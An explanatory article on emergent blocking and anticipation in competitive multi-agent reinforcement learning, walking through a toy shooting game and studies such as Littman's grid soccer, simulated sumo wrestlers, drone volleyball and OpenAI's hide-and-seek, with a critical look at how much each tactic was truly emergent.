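# Emergent tactics in multi-agent reinforcement learning: how agents learn to anticipate and block opponents

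## How a reward for winning can produce blocking

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error. After the agent acts, it receives a number called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment. When they compete, one agent's gain is another's loss. Researchers have trained competing agents to play board games, poker, video games and football, and to race drones.

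Some of these agents learn *emergent tactics*, which are recognisable ways to gain an advantage over an opponent that are not specified by any reward term or script. For example, a defender stands between the attacker and the goal, or a racer forces a rival wide. Some of these tactics also involve *anticipation*, which means acting on where the opponent or the ball will be rather than where it is now. If one player can only score by getting past another, rewarding the second player for winning already rewards it for getting in the way. The harder questions are when an agent will discover this, and whether the tactic will still work against an opponent the agent has never faced.

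### Learning from reward

The standard description of a task for a single learner is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where everything is), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the current state includes everything relevant to what happens next, so the learner can ignore earlier states and actions.

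The agent's *policy*, now usually a neural network, maps what the agent observes to what it does. Training searches for a policy with a high expected sum of rewards, and most methods discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.9, a goal ten steps away counts about 35% as much as a goal scored now, which favors policies that score sooner.

A reward given only at rare events, such as a goal or a win, is a *sparse reward*. It directly reflects the designer's aim, but agents learn slowly from it, because an untrained agent moving at random seldom scores, and when it does, the reward doesn't indicate which earlier moves mattered. Designers therefore often add a *shaping reward* for intermediate behaviour, such as moving toward the ball.

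A second aid is the *critic*, a network that learns the value function, which estimates the future reward expected from a situation. When an action leads to a better situation than the critic had predicted, the training algorithm makes that action more likely. Stepping into the attacker's path earns no immediate reward, but if attackers score less often when the defender is there, the critic's estimate for the defender rises and the algorithm reinforces the step.

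The corresponding model for two or more learners is the Markov game. Each agent has its own actions and its own reward, and the next state depends on all their actions. In a two-player *zero-sum* game, a single reward is enough because one player maximises it and the other minimises it.

When an agent's opponent is also learning, the agent's task changes during training. An opponent with a fixed policy is simply part of the environment. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of training methods for the strategy game StarCraft II, uses this point to explain why ordinary single-agent algorithms still work once the trainer has picked an opponent. But an opponent that is still learning can respond differently to the same action in the same state later in training. A defender that has correctly learned to cover the left must adapt when the attacker switches to the right. Each improvement on one side therefore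 gives the other side a new problem to solve.

### A shooting game

The smallest useful example has one shot in it. An attacker shoots left or right, and at the same moment a defender covers one side. The chance of a goal is:

| | Defender covers left | Defender covers right |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker shoots left | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Attacker shoots right | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The attacker gets +1 for a goal and the defender gets −1. Neither receives anything for being on the correct side.

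Suppose the attacker shoots left 80% of the time. A defender who covers left concedes 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 goals per shot, while one who covers right concedes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. A learner that tries both and keeps the one that concedes less will end up covering left, so it will learn to block. Covering left is the *best response* in this case, the policy that does best against a given, fixed opponent.

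More generally, if the attacker shoots left with probability *p*, covering left concedes 0.8 − 0.6*p* and covering right concedes 0.3 + 0.6*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 5/12. Above that, the defender should cover left; below it, right. So the best response is to cover the favoured side, with "favoured" measured against 5/12 and not against one half. (Covering left lowers the chance of a left shot by 0.7, while covering right lowers the chance of a right shot by only 0.5, so the left deserves attention a little sooner.)

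The attacker can do the same calculation. If the defender covers left with probability *q*, a left shot scores with probability 0.9 − 0.7*q* and a right shot with probability 0.3 + 0.5*q*. These are equal at *q* = 1/2. When the attacker shoots left 5/12 of the time and the defender covers each side half the time, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. This pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*, and the probability of a goal there, 0.55, is the value of the game. Each player is using a *mixed strategy*, choosing between actions at random with fixed probabilities.

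If an attacker always shoots left, the defender learns to cover left every time, and the scoring rate falls to 0.2. The *exploitability* of a policy is how far its result against a best-responding opponent falls below the game's equilibrium value, which here is 0.55. This attacker's exploitability is therefore 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35. For an attacker who always shoots right, it is 0.25. For one who picks a side by coin toss, it is only 0.05, because the defender's best reply is to cover left, which holds the scoring rate to 0.5.

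Some papers average over both players. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) takes half the difference between the score of a best-responding attacker against the given defender and the score of the given attacker against a best-responding defender. For the pair "always shoot left, always cover left", this is (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.3, which is also the mean of the attacker's 0.35 and the defender's 0.25.

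When the attacker in this small game mixes at exactly 5/12, every defence concedes 0.55, including one that always stays on the left. The attacker's choices then have no pattern to exploit, so the defender gets no extra reward for trying to predict them. A defender guessing right far more often than chance is therefore evidence that its opponent's play had a pattern and that the defender learned it.

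### Choosing whom to train against

Most of the methods that follow are versions of *self-play*, which trains an agent against current or earlier copies of itself. The simplest version always uses the latest copy. In the shooting game, agents trained this way cycle if they always learn an exact best response. The attacker shoots left, the defender learns to cover left, the attacker switches to the right, the defender follows, and the left is open again. Although each step is a best response to the last, neither agent gets closer to equilibrium. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that training against the latest copy works when strategies can be ranked from worse to better, but may cycle when they beat each other in a ring.

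The usual remedy is to store past policies in an *opponent pool* and draw training opponents from it, sometimes from the whole history and sometimes only from the most recent part. Fictitious play, an older idea from game theory, shows why this can help. Each player best-responds to the opponent's average behaviour so far. In the shooting game, the defender covers left if more than 5/12 of past shots went left, and the attacker shoots left if the defender has covered left less than half the time. Each choice is still deterministic, but in two-player zero-sum games the long-run averages converge to equilibrium.

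*Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) extended fictitious play to games with many moves and replaced the exact calculations with machine learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) introduced a neural version in which each agent has two networks. One learns an approximate best response to the other players' past behaviour. The other learns to imitate the agent's own past best responses, which approximates its average strategy. On Leduc poker, a simplified poker game with six cards, the method approached an equilibrium, while common reinforcement learning methods diverged. The guarantee of approaching an equilibrium applies to the average policy, so it doesn't cover an agent that deploys only its newest network.

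Sampling past opponents uniformly wastes many games on those the agent already beats. To train AlphaStar, a StarCraft II agent, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*) weighted each stored opponent by a function of *x*, the agent's probability of beating it. The default function was (1 − *x*) raised to some power. If the power is one and the agent beats three opponents 100%, 50% and 10% of the time, their weights are 0, 0.5 and 0.9. The agent then never plays the first, and plays the second in about 36% of games and the third in about 64%.

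They also widened the pool into a *league* by adding agents trained in other ways. The main agents tried to beat everyone. Main exploiters trained only against the main agents and looked for their weaknesses, while league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could handle. DeepMind (2019), which built AlphaStar, compared the exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws rather than trying to beat everyone themselves. The main agents played 35% of their games in plain self-play, 50% against all past players with the weighting above, and 15% against past exploiters and old versions they had forgotten how to beat. The full run lasted 44 days and created almost 900 players. In smaller comparison runs, plain self-play produced strong agents that were more likely to forget how to beat their own past versions.

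There are two reasons not to assume that the more elaborate training methods work better. First, a pool is a small sample of everything an opponent could do, and choosing a good sample is still a research problem. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls building a small population that represents the full game a central challenge, and finds that standard ways of adding members can be inefficient. Second, simple methods may work better than their reputation suggests. Rudolph and colleagues carried out 7,000 training runs on five games (liar's dice, plus versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves) and measured exploitability exactly. Methods based on fictitious play and related ideas did not outperform well-tuned general-purpose algorithms in ordinary self-play. The tuned algorithms included a stronger than usual bonus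 for keeping action choices random, which is roughly what the shooting game suggests would help. The researchers caution that four of the five games resemble one another, that they tested one representative of each family, and that they stopped every run at ten million steps. None of the games involves bodies that take time to move, so the result is only suggestive for football or racing.

### Littman's grid soccer

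Blocking appeared in one of the field's founding papers. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) describes a game between two players on a four-by-five grid. On each turn, both players choose to move north, south, east or west or to stand still, and the program carries out their moves in random order. A player who takes the ball into the correct goal scores a point, the board resets, and the ball goes to either player at random. The discount factor is 0.9.

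Players are rewarded only for goals, and blocking helps them mainly because of one further rule. If a player tries to enter the square the other occupies, the move fails and the ball goes to the player who was standing there. As Littman remarks, a good defence is then to stand where the other player wants to go.

Littman compared two learning algorithms. Ordinary Q-learning keeps one number, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for every state *s* and action *a*: an estimate of the discounted reward that follows. After each step it moves the number toward the reward just received plus γ times the best number available in the next state. What the opponent did on that step never enters the table. Minimax-Q, which Littman introduced, keeps a number *Q*(*s*, *a*, *o*) for each combination with an opponent's action *o*. For any one state these numbers form a small table like that of the shooting game, and the algorithm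 solves it for the mixed strategy π with the best worst case:

*V*(*s*) = max over π of min over *o* of Σₐ π(*a*) *Q*(*s*, *a*, *o*)

It then updates with

*Q*(*s*, *a*, *o*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*, *o*) + α [*r* + γ *V*(*s*′)]

where *r* is the reward, *s*′ the next state and α a learning rate that shrinks over time. Given the shooting table, minimax-Q would return 5/12 and a value of 0.55. Q-learning would store one average for each side, pick the higher, and shoot there every time.

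Littman trained each algorithm twice, for a million steps each time, once against a player moving at random and once against another learner of the same design. He then froze the four policies and tested each against three opponents: a random player, a hand-built player with simple fixed rules for scoring and blocking, and a "challenger", which was a new Q-learner trained to beat that one policy. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

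| Policy | Against random | Against hand-built | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, trained against random | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The four policies' results against the random player hardly differ. Their results against the hand-built player give the wrong ranking, at least if the worst case is what matters, because the policy that beat it most often, Q-learning trained against Q-learning, never scored against its challenger. Littman judged that this policy had by luck found a defence that was perfect against the hand-built player. He wrote that the two Q-learners could have ranked in the opposite order against a slightly different opponent.

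The zeros occur because a deterministic player does the same thing whenever it is in the same state, so an opponent can learn to block it. Littman describes a position in which the player with the ball faces a defender and can usefully either stand still or step south. If it always steps south, the defender can wait on that square and take the ball. If it always stands still, the defender can stand still too, and neither player moves again before the game is called off. The attacker can guarantee itself an opening only by choosing randomly between the two moves, and Q-learning doesn't look for random policies. The challenger loses nothing by being deterministic, because playing against a frozen opponent is an ordinary Markov decision process, and every such process has a deterministic optimal policy.

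The minimax-Q policies did better against challengers but were still beatable. The game is symmetric, so an equilibrium player should break even against any challenger, and their win rates of 35.0% and 37.5% are well below that. Littman attributes this to the algorithm not having converged after a million steps. The evidence is also limited in other ways. He repeated the challenger training three times but reported only the first round, and the case for learned blocking rests on win rates and his reading of a few policies, with no count of how often players blocked each other.

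Training a challenger against a frozen policy is still how researchers estimate exploitability in games too large for an exact answer. The experiments in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) do it both ways, with exact best responses in small random games and a trained exploiter in video games such as slime volleyball. A trained exploiter can only show that an agent is *at least* so exploitable, since a better one might have found more. (Modern agents have not been immune to attackers trained on this plan.)

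In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recounts criticism of freezing the policy before testing. Critics argued that an agent that keeps learning may not need a mixed strategy, because it can adjust when an opponent exploits a move it overuses. Littman accepted that the split between training and testing is awkward but still thought it reasonable to ask for a finished policy that holds up without further learning. His 1994 paper had already noted that an opponent could lead a continual learner into a bad habit and then exploit it. In the retrospective, Littman also acknowledges a flaw in the training. An uncooperative opponent may keep the learner out of large parts of the game, and the learner will then play those parts very badly when a test takes it there.

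### What "without explicit design" can mean

The common claim that tactics like these arise without explicit design can mean at least three things, and it may be true of a case in one sense but not in another.

The weakest claim is that nobody scripted the tactic. This is true of all four of Littman's learned policies but not of his hand-built player, which blocked by following rules he wrote.

A stronger claim is that no term in the reward function rewards the tactic. An agent rewarded for scoring goals and for moving toward the ball could still meet this condition for blocking, since neither term rewards obstructing an opponent. But the reward for moving toward the ball leads the agent to places where it can easily discover blocking, and it might never have reached them otherwise.

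The strongest claim is that agents learned a tactic from the result of the game alone, with no shaping. This holds for Littman's soccer players but not for AlphaStar, although AlphaStar's main reward was simply +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Vinyals and colleagues first trained it to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning they then penalised it for drifting away from the imitation policy, and part of the time they rewarded the main agents for following build orders sampled from human games. They report that the human data was critical to good performance. So when AlphaStar uses a tactic that human players also use, the reward for winning may have selected the tactic without having produced it.

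Even a case that meets all three criteria depends on many design choices. People chose what the agents can observe, how bodies and balls move, the order in which the tasks get harder, and who the opponents are. In grid soccer, blocking is useful because the rules give the ball to the stationary player in a collision, and a different collision rule could have made it useless. The shape of the field also matters. Littman recalls a critic who proposed a hexagonal grid, apparently because play on the rectangular one stays in the middle. In StarCraft II, Vinyals and colleagues found that letting the agent act faster made it weaker, possibly because it then focused on fine control of units and learned fewer strategies.

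The choice of opponent can matter as much as any of these. Littman's two Q-learners had the same algorithm, settings, rules and reward, but trained against different opponents. One won 26.1% of its games against the hand-built player, and the other won 76.3%.

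## Simulated wrestlers, tacklers and goalkeepers

A player in Littman's grid soccer can block by standing still, but an agent with a jointed body first has to learn not to fall over. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues gave an early demonstration that competition can produce blocking and several other tactics in such bodies too. They used the MuJoCo physics simulator and two bodies: a four-legged "ant" with eight powered joints and a humanoid with seventeen.

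### Four games and their rewards

Each game has two agents, and the competition reward arrives only at the end.

| Game | Aim | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Reach the opposite side first | Winner +1000, loser −1000; −1000 each if neither arrives |
| You Shall Not Pass | One agent runs for the far side, the other stops it | Runner +1000 if it arrives, otherwise −1000. Blocker −1000 if the runner arrives; otherwise +1000 if the blocker is standing, 0 if it has fallen |
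| Sumo | Knock the other agent down or push it out of the ring | Winner +1000, loser −1000; −1000 each for a draw |
| Kick and Defend | Kick a ball past a keeper | Winner +1000, loser −1000. A successful keeper gets +500 more for touching the ball and +500 more for still standing |

These rules affect how much of the blocking counts as emergent. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker is assigned the task of blocking, so only the way it blocks can be emergent. The keeper gets a bonus for touching the ball, which directly rewards a save. Bansal and colleagues added the two keeper bonuses because they made the defending look more realistic.

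Run to Goal is the clearest example of emergent blocking, because neither agent is assigned to obstruct the other. If neither reaches its goal, both get −1000, the same as for a loss, so blocking helps an agent only if it then reaches its own goal first. Sumo also penalizes draws, so an agent gains nothing by merely avoiding defeat. These draw penalties mean that the games are not strictly zero-sum, so fictitious play's guarantee of approaching an equilibrium doesn't cover them.

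### A reward that fades out

The competition reward is a very sparse one, since a humanoid that moves at random will almost never kick a ball past a keeper. Bansal and colleagues therefore started with a shaping reward at every step, which they called the exploration reward, and gradually replaced it with the competition reward. If *s*ₜ is the exploration reward at step *t* and *R* is the result of the game, the agent receives

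α*s*ₜ at every step, plus (1 − α)*R* at the last step.

The factor α falls linearly to zero over the first 500 training iterations, or 1,000 for Kick and Defend. When α is 0.5, a win earns a reward of 500 and each step earns half its exploration reward. Each iteration uses 409,600 time steps, so α reaches zero after about 205 million steps in most of the games. This is only 10–15% of a typical run, and the agents train on results alone for the rest.

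The exploration reward covered more than standing and walking. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker earned more at each step the further the runner was from its goal. The keeper earned more the further the ball was from the goal. Both defenders were therefore rewarded directly for defending well while they learned to move, so they did not learn to defend from wins and losses alone. But as Bansal and colleagues rightly stress, nothing in the reward described ducking, feinting or raising an arm.

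Bansal and colleagues also trained agents that kept the exploration reward throughout, in addition to the reward for winning, to see how much the exploration reward shaped the final behaviour. Agents whose exploration reward faded beat agents that kept it, in sumo and on both sides of Kick and Defend, in tests of 800 games at various points in training. The agents that kept the exploration reward had found ways to collect it instead of winning. The sumo wrestlers stood and moved toward the centre of the ring, the keeper stayed upright without learning to defend, and the kicker carried the ball toward the goal with its body. The exploration reward was not enough to produce good play, but the researchers still considered it crucial because without it the agents could not find the reward for winning at all.

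### Drawing opponents from the past

Training each agent against the newest version of its opponent went badly. In Run to Goal with ants, one agent pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. This problem differs from the cycling in the shooting game. An agent that loses every time gets −1000 whatever it tries, so it can't learn from the result which attempts were better. It will sometimes beat an older, weaker version of the same opponent, and those wins give it something to learn from again.

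Bansal and colleagues therefore used an opponent pool and drew one stored version at random for each game. If the opponent has been through *v* iterations, the method draws uniformly from the versions between δ*v* and *v*, where δ is a number from 0 to 1. At iteration 1,000, δ = 1 always gives the newest version, δ = 0.5 gives any version from 500 to 1,000, and δ = 0 gives any version at all. After the game, the learning agent updates its own network and leaves the old opponent unchanged.

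Bansal and colleagues compared four values of δ in sumo by having agents trained with each value play each other. They averaged win rates from 30 points in training, spaced 100 iterations apart after the first 3,000, and used 800 games for each win rate. The table gives each agent's average result against the other three, and the remaining games were draws.

| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
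|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest version only (δ = 1) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Newest fifth (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Newest half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Humanoids learned best against opponents drawn from the newest half of their past versions, while ants learned best against opponents drawn from the whole history. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this is because an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing from it, whereas an untrained ant is still an obstacle in a small ring.

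Bansal and colleagues also conclude that training against the newest version of an opponent is worst, but the evidence is uneven. This method produced the fewest wins for both ants and humanoids, though among ants it was only two percentage points behind two of the alternatives, and among humanoids the agent trained on the whole history lost about as often. The comparison also appears to rest on one training run per setting, and they report that runs with different random seeds often led to different behaviour. I trust the gap between 63% and 25% more than the smaller ones.

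### What the agents did

The same reward led to different tactics in different bodies. In Run to Goal, the ants blocked each other and used their legs to topple the rival, while the humanoids mostly dodged each other and ran, occasionally colliding. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker learned to raise a hand, and the runner eventually learned to duck under it. The sumo humanoids adopted a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In another sumo run, one agent learned to charge and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. The kicker darted left and right near the ball, apparently to fool the keeper. The keeper moved in response and used its arms and legs to stop the ball. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a summary for general readers, also mentions tackling, catching and diving for the ball.

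All of these descriptions come from watching videos. Bansal and colleagues measured who won, but did not report how often agents ducked or feinted, or how much it helped. The raised hand followed by the duck looks like one side adapting to the other, much as the defender follows the attacker in the shooting game, but a highlight video can't show how regularly this happened.

The goalkeeper's network received the kicker's joint angles as well as the ball's position, so it had the information it needed to anticipate the kick. But a goalkeeper could also react without anticipating the shot, by shuffling sideways to stay opposite the kicker. Distinguishing the two would require knowing whether the goalkeeper committed to the correct side before the kicker's foot met the ball.

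### Wrestlers in the wind

Bansal and colleagues measured one skill, staying upright, outside the game in which it was learned. They took a humanoid trained in sumo, removed its opponent, and pushed it with a simulated wind. Zeros replaced its network's usual inputs about the opponent. The humanoid had 50 time steps to settle, after which a gust struck every 50 steps and lost a tenth of its strength per step. For comparison, they applied the same wind to a humanoid trained alone to walk. The table shows the average number of steps before a fall over 200 episodes, each limited to 500 steps. For the sumo agent, leaving the ring also ended the count.

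| Initial force of each gust | Sumo agent | Walking agent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 | 179 |
| 300 | 327 | 139 |
| 400 | 247 | 116 |
| 500 | 181 | 103 |
| 600 | 123 | 95 |

The sumo agent lasted about twice as long as the walking agent in the lighter winds, but only 28 steps longer in the strongest. OpenAI wrote that the walking agents "would fall over immediately", but these figures don't support a claim that strong.

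It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from competition. The walking agent had learned to move forward without ever being shoved, whereas the sumo agent had been shoved throughout its training. An agent trained alone to withstand random pushes would have been a more informative comparison. The skill that carried over was balance, so the test doesn't show whether a tactic learned against one opponent works against another.

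After very long training, agents did well against their usual opponents but poorly against others, such as those from a run with a different random seed. Bansal and colleagues trained three policies together, each facing current and past versions of all three. They matched the best of these against the best of three policies trained separately. Training together helped humanoids considerably but made little difference to ants, perhaps because the ants' behaviour varied too little between runs. OpenAI released the trained agents, and other researchers later trained opponents to defeat them.

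### Starting from human movement

Bansal's agents had to learn to move and to compete at the same time. Won, Gopinath and Hodgins separated the two in *Control Strategies for Physically Simulated Characters Performing Two-player Competitive Sports* (2021). Their simulated boxers and fencers first learned basic skills from recordings of human movement, then learned strategy by competing.

Training characters on recordings of human movement makes it harder to tell what they learned from competition. If the recordings include a boxer dodging a punch, the character doesn't have to invent the movement, only learn when to use it. The timing can still be an emergent tactic, but a video of a convincing dodge is weaker evidence of one than it would be if the agent had trained without recordings.

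In *Neural Categorical Priors for Physics-Based Character Control* (2023), the evidence for defence and dodging also comes from what the researchers saw in the video. The boxers trained for about four and a half days, mostly against past opponents chosen with the kind of weighting that AlphaStar used. The researchers saved 110 versions and played 100 matches between every pair. The ratings computed from these matches rose over training, so later versions generally beat earlier ones, but the ratings can't show whether dodging caused the improvement.

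*RoboStriker* (2026) takes a similar approach to humanoid boxing. Its agents use the neural version of fictitious play to learn strategy, choosing among movements that a pretrained network can produce. The paper's analysis of how close the agents come to equilibrium applies only when both boxers are limited to these movements.

### An unplanned shot in drone volleyball

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, offer a better view of a tactic appearing, because they describe play before and after. Two teams of three simulated drones hit a ball over a net, with at most three touches per side. Training had three stages:

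1. Individual drones learned seven skills, such as passing, setting and attacking, each with its own detailed shaping reward.
2. With those skills frozen, a team policy learned which drone should use which skill. Its reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus a term for touching the ball. The trainers treated each stored team policy as one move in a table like that of the shooting game, solved for the equilibrium, and drew opponents with those probabilities.
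3. The skills and the team policy trained together on the reward from stage 2, with a penalty for letting a skill drift too far from its earlier form.

In the first two stages, teams always passed, set and attacked. After the third stage, the setter sometimes sent the ball straight over the net on the second touch, which volleyball players call a dump. The team policy adapted by having the would-be attacker hover. No reward term specifically encouraged the dump, and the bonus for touching the ball would, if anything, favour using all three touches.

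Teams from the third stage won 71.5% of games against teams from the second, but Zhang and colleagues illustrate the dump with a single rally, so it is unknown how much the dump contributed to that improvement. The opponents may also have been vulnerable to it simply because they had learned to expect three touches. The results come mainly from simulation, with only preliminary trials on real drones.

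### Learning the movements themselves through competition

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, return to training agents without recordings of human movement. Their agents play sumo, fencing, air hockey or boxing against past versions of themselves. A high-level policy observes the opponent and chooses one of five or six skills every ten steps. A low-level policy turns that choice into movement and observes only the agent's own body. An additional reward makes the skills distinguishable, so a person can later control the agent with one button per skill.

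The boxing agents learned to punch and to raise their arms in what looks like a guard. Switching from one particular skill to another made them lean back, which helped them evade or absorb punches. The reverse switch produced a strong forward punch. Since the low-level policy receives no information about the opponent, any anticipation must come from the high-level policy's choice of when to switch.

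The shaping reward here never fades, unlike Bansal's exploration reward. In sumo, an agent gets 2 points for every metre it moves the opponent toward the nearest edge, so pushing an opponent out from the centre of the 8-metre-wide arena earns 8 points, compared with 20 for winning. The designers therefore rewarded pushing directly. Guarding is more plausibly emergent, because the boxing reward subtracts damage received but has no term for raising the arms.

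Four people each played five games of sumo against the final agent and won two of the 20 between them. The test was small, but it is one of the few in this line of work against opponents from outside the training process. Rho and colleagues identified the guard from posture and did not report how many punches it stopped.

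## Hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The agents could therefore block opponents with objects, whereas simulated wrestlers can use only their own bodies. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to wall themselves in, the seekers learned to climb over the walls using ramps, and the hiders learned to put the ramps out of reach before the seekers could use them.

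### The game

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a physics simulator, on a floor with randomly placed walls, boxes and ramps. Agents move by applying a force to themselves, so they don't have to learn to walk. They can grab and drag objects in front of them, and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 steps (40%), the seekers can't move and nobody earns a reward, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the room. On each remaining step, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite reward. Agents also lose 10 points for going too far outside the play area.

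The agents receive this reward at every step, whereas Bansal's wrestlers received a sparse reward of ±1000 at the end of a match. The reward is the score of the game, with no term for touching, moving or locking anything. The hide-and-seek agents started from random networks and, apart from the boundary penalty, learned only from this score, so they otherwise meet the strictest meaning of "without explicit design".

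The agents had some help with perception. OpenAI explains that the network received a list of separate objects and their properties, so the agents never had to work out from an image where one box ended and another began. The list left out anything behind the agent or hidden from view. During training, the critic could also use information about objects and agents that the policy couldn't see.

### How opponents set each other's lessons

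A few months earlier, *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) had described the process that Baker and colleagues hoped for. In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks, usually designed by a researcher, that makes a hard skill easier to learn. In an *autocurriculum*, the learners generate the sequence themselves, because each one changes the problem facing the others as it adapts.

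Leibo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person alone at a Go board, placing black stones to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player discovers that the best solution is to put stones all along the edge, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player joins with white stones, the task becomes the game of Go.

A player whose opponent changes strategy must learn both which strategy to adopt in reply and how to carry it out through basic movements. The shooting game at the start had only the first problem, since covering the left was a single action. In hide-and-seek, a seeker that wants to get in over the wall has to find a ramp, drag it to the right place, let go, and climb. Leibo and colleagues add that a learner doesn't need to seek out novelty, because the changing opponent will lead it into new situations as it follows its reward.

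The lessons don't necessarily get harder, because the players may cycle through the same few strategies, as they can in the shooting game.

### The six phases

Baker and colleagues identified six phases in the main version of the game. The counts are approximate running totals.

| Phase | Games played before it appears | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Early in training | Seekers chase, hiders run away |
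| Shelters | 25 million | Hiders move boxes together or against walls and lock them |
| Ramps | 100 million | Seekers move ramps to the shelter and climb in |
| Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers ride on top of a box to the shelter |
| Surf defence | More than 380 million | Hiders lock every box before building |

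Once the seekers can chase well, running away is a poor way to hide, because the whole team is penalized if even one hider is visible. A box in a doorway blocks the view for as long as it stays there, and the hiders can put it in place unopposed during the preparation time. The hiders also learned to divide the work, often with each one fetching its own box.

Once the hiders had closed themselves inside a shelter, chasing no longer helped the seekers, who lost a point on every step however they moved around the floor. Ramps had been of little use while the hiders were in the open, but they were now the only way in. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to use them, perhaps because they had to get many movements right before receiving their first reward.

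The hiders learned to counter the seekers' use of ramps after only 10 million more episodes. They could already drag and lock objects, so they mainly had to start doing this to ramps. The reward hadn't changed, but locking a ramp, which used to waste preparation time, became worthwhile once the seekers could use ramps.

Hiders can defend against ramps without predicting what the particular seekers they face will do, although locking the ramps while the seekers are still frozen looks like anticipation. A hider that always locks the ramps, because it did badly in games where it didn't, would behave the same way. Pairing hiders with seekers that had never learned to use ramps would test this. If the hiders still locked the ramps, they would be following a good habit rather than predicting what those seekers would do.

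The hiders' defence held for the next 270 million games. Then the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building, so the seekers had none to ride. Baker and colleagues think the game as it stands probably has no further phases.

The evidence for this sequence is stronger than that from the highlight videos of wrestlers, because the researchers also tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. *AutoDIME* (2022), which used a smaller version of the game, explains how to interpret such measurements. If ramps start to move further over a whole game, the seekers are probably dragging them to shelters. If the increase occurs during the preparation time, the hiders must be moving them, since the seekers can't move yet. One limit, which OpenAI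 mentions, is that total movement doesn't show the direction in which an agent moved an object.

### Expected tactics and physics quirks

In the first four phases, agents use the objects much as a person would. The designers supplied boxes that block the view, ramps that reach over walls, and a lock that the other team can't undo. They didn't reward agents for using any of these, but they had made shelters and ramp attacks possible, and they expected ramp defence to be the last strategy to emerge.

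Box surfing is possible because the simulation lets agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they are touching the ground. An agent standing on a box can grip it and push itself forward, and the box moves with it. A person standing on a real crate could not move it this way. Baker and colleagues list surfing among the ways agents exploited inaccuracies in the environment's design, but they left it in and count it as one of the six phases. Letting agents push themselves only when they are on the floor would presumably have removed surfing, and surf defence with it.

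*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising AI behaviour, includes two other exploits that appeared during this project's development. Before the environment had boundaries, hiders could escape by running away endlessly, until the penalty for leaving the play area stopped this. Agents also pushed ramps through solid walls. According to OpenAI's own list, as relayed by the technology site Packt Hub, seekers could also launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

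All of these tactics are rewarded equally. Locking a ramp and pushing it through a wall both deny it to the seekers, so the reward doesn't favor locking, even though only locking would work with real objects. An emergent tactic that looks clever may therefore not work in a more accurate simulator. The tactics from the first four phases probably would, at least in outline.

### What the sequence depends on

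The later phases appeared only after a great deal of training. The learning algorithm gathers a batch of experience before each update, and the default batch contained 64,000 chunks of ten steps each. With this batch size, agents took 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. The table gives a somewhat lower figure of 110 million games, which shows that the counts are rough. With batches of 32,000, agents needed about the same number of games but more time. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, they never reached ramp defence within the number of games allowed.

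One plausible reason is that seekers rarely succeed with a ramp at first. A small batch may contain hardly any of these successes, and chance variation in the other games then outweighs their effect on learning. Whatever the reason, a team with less computing power could have run the same game with the same reward and reported no ramp defence, and a team that stopped after 300 million games would have missed box surfing.

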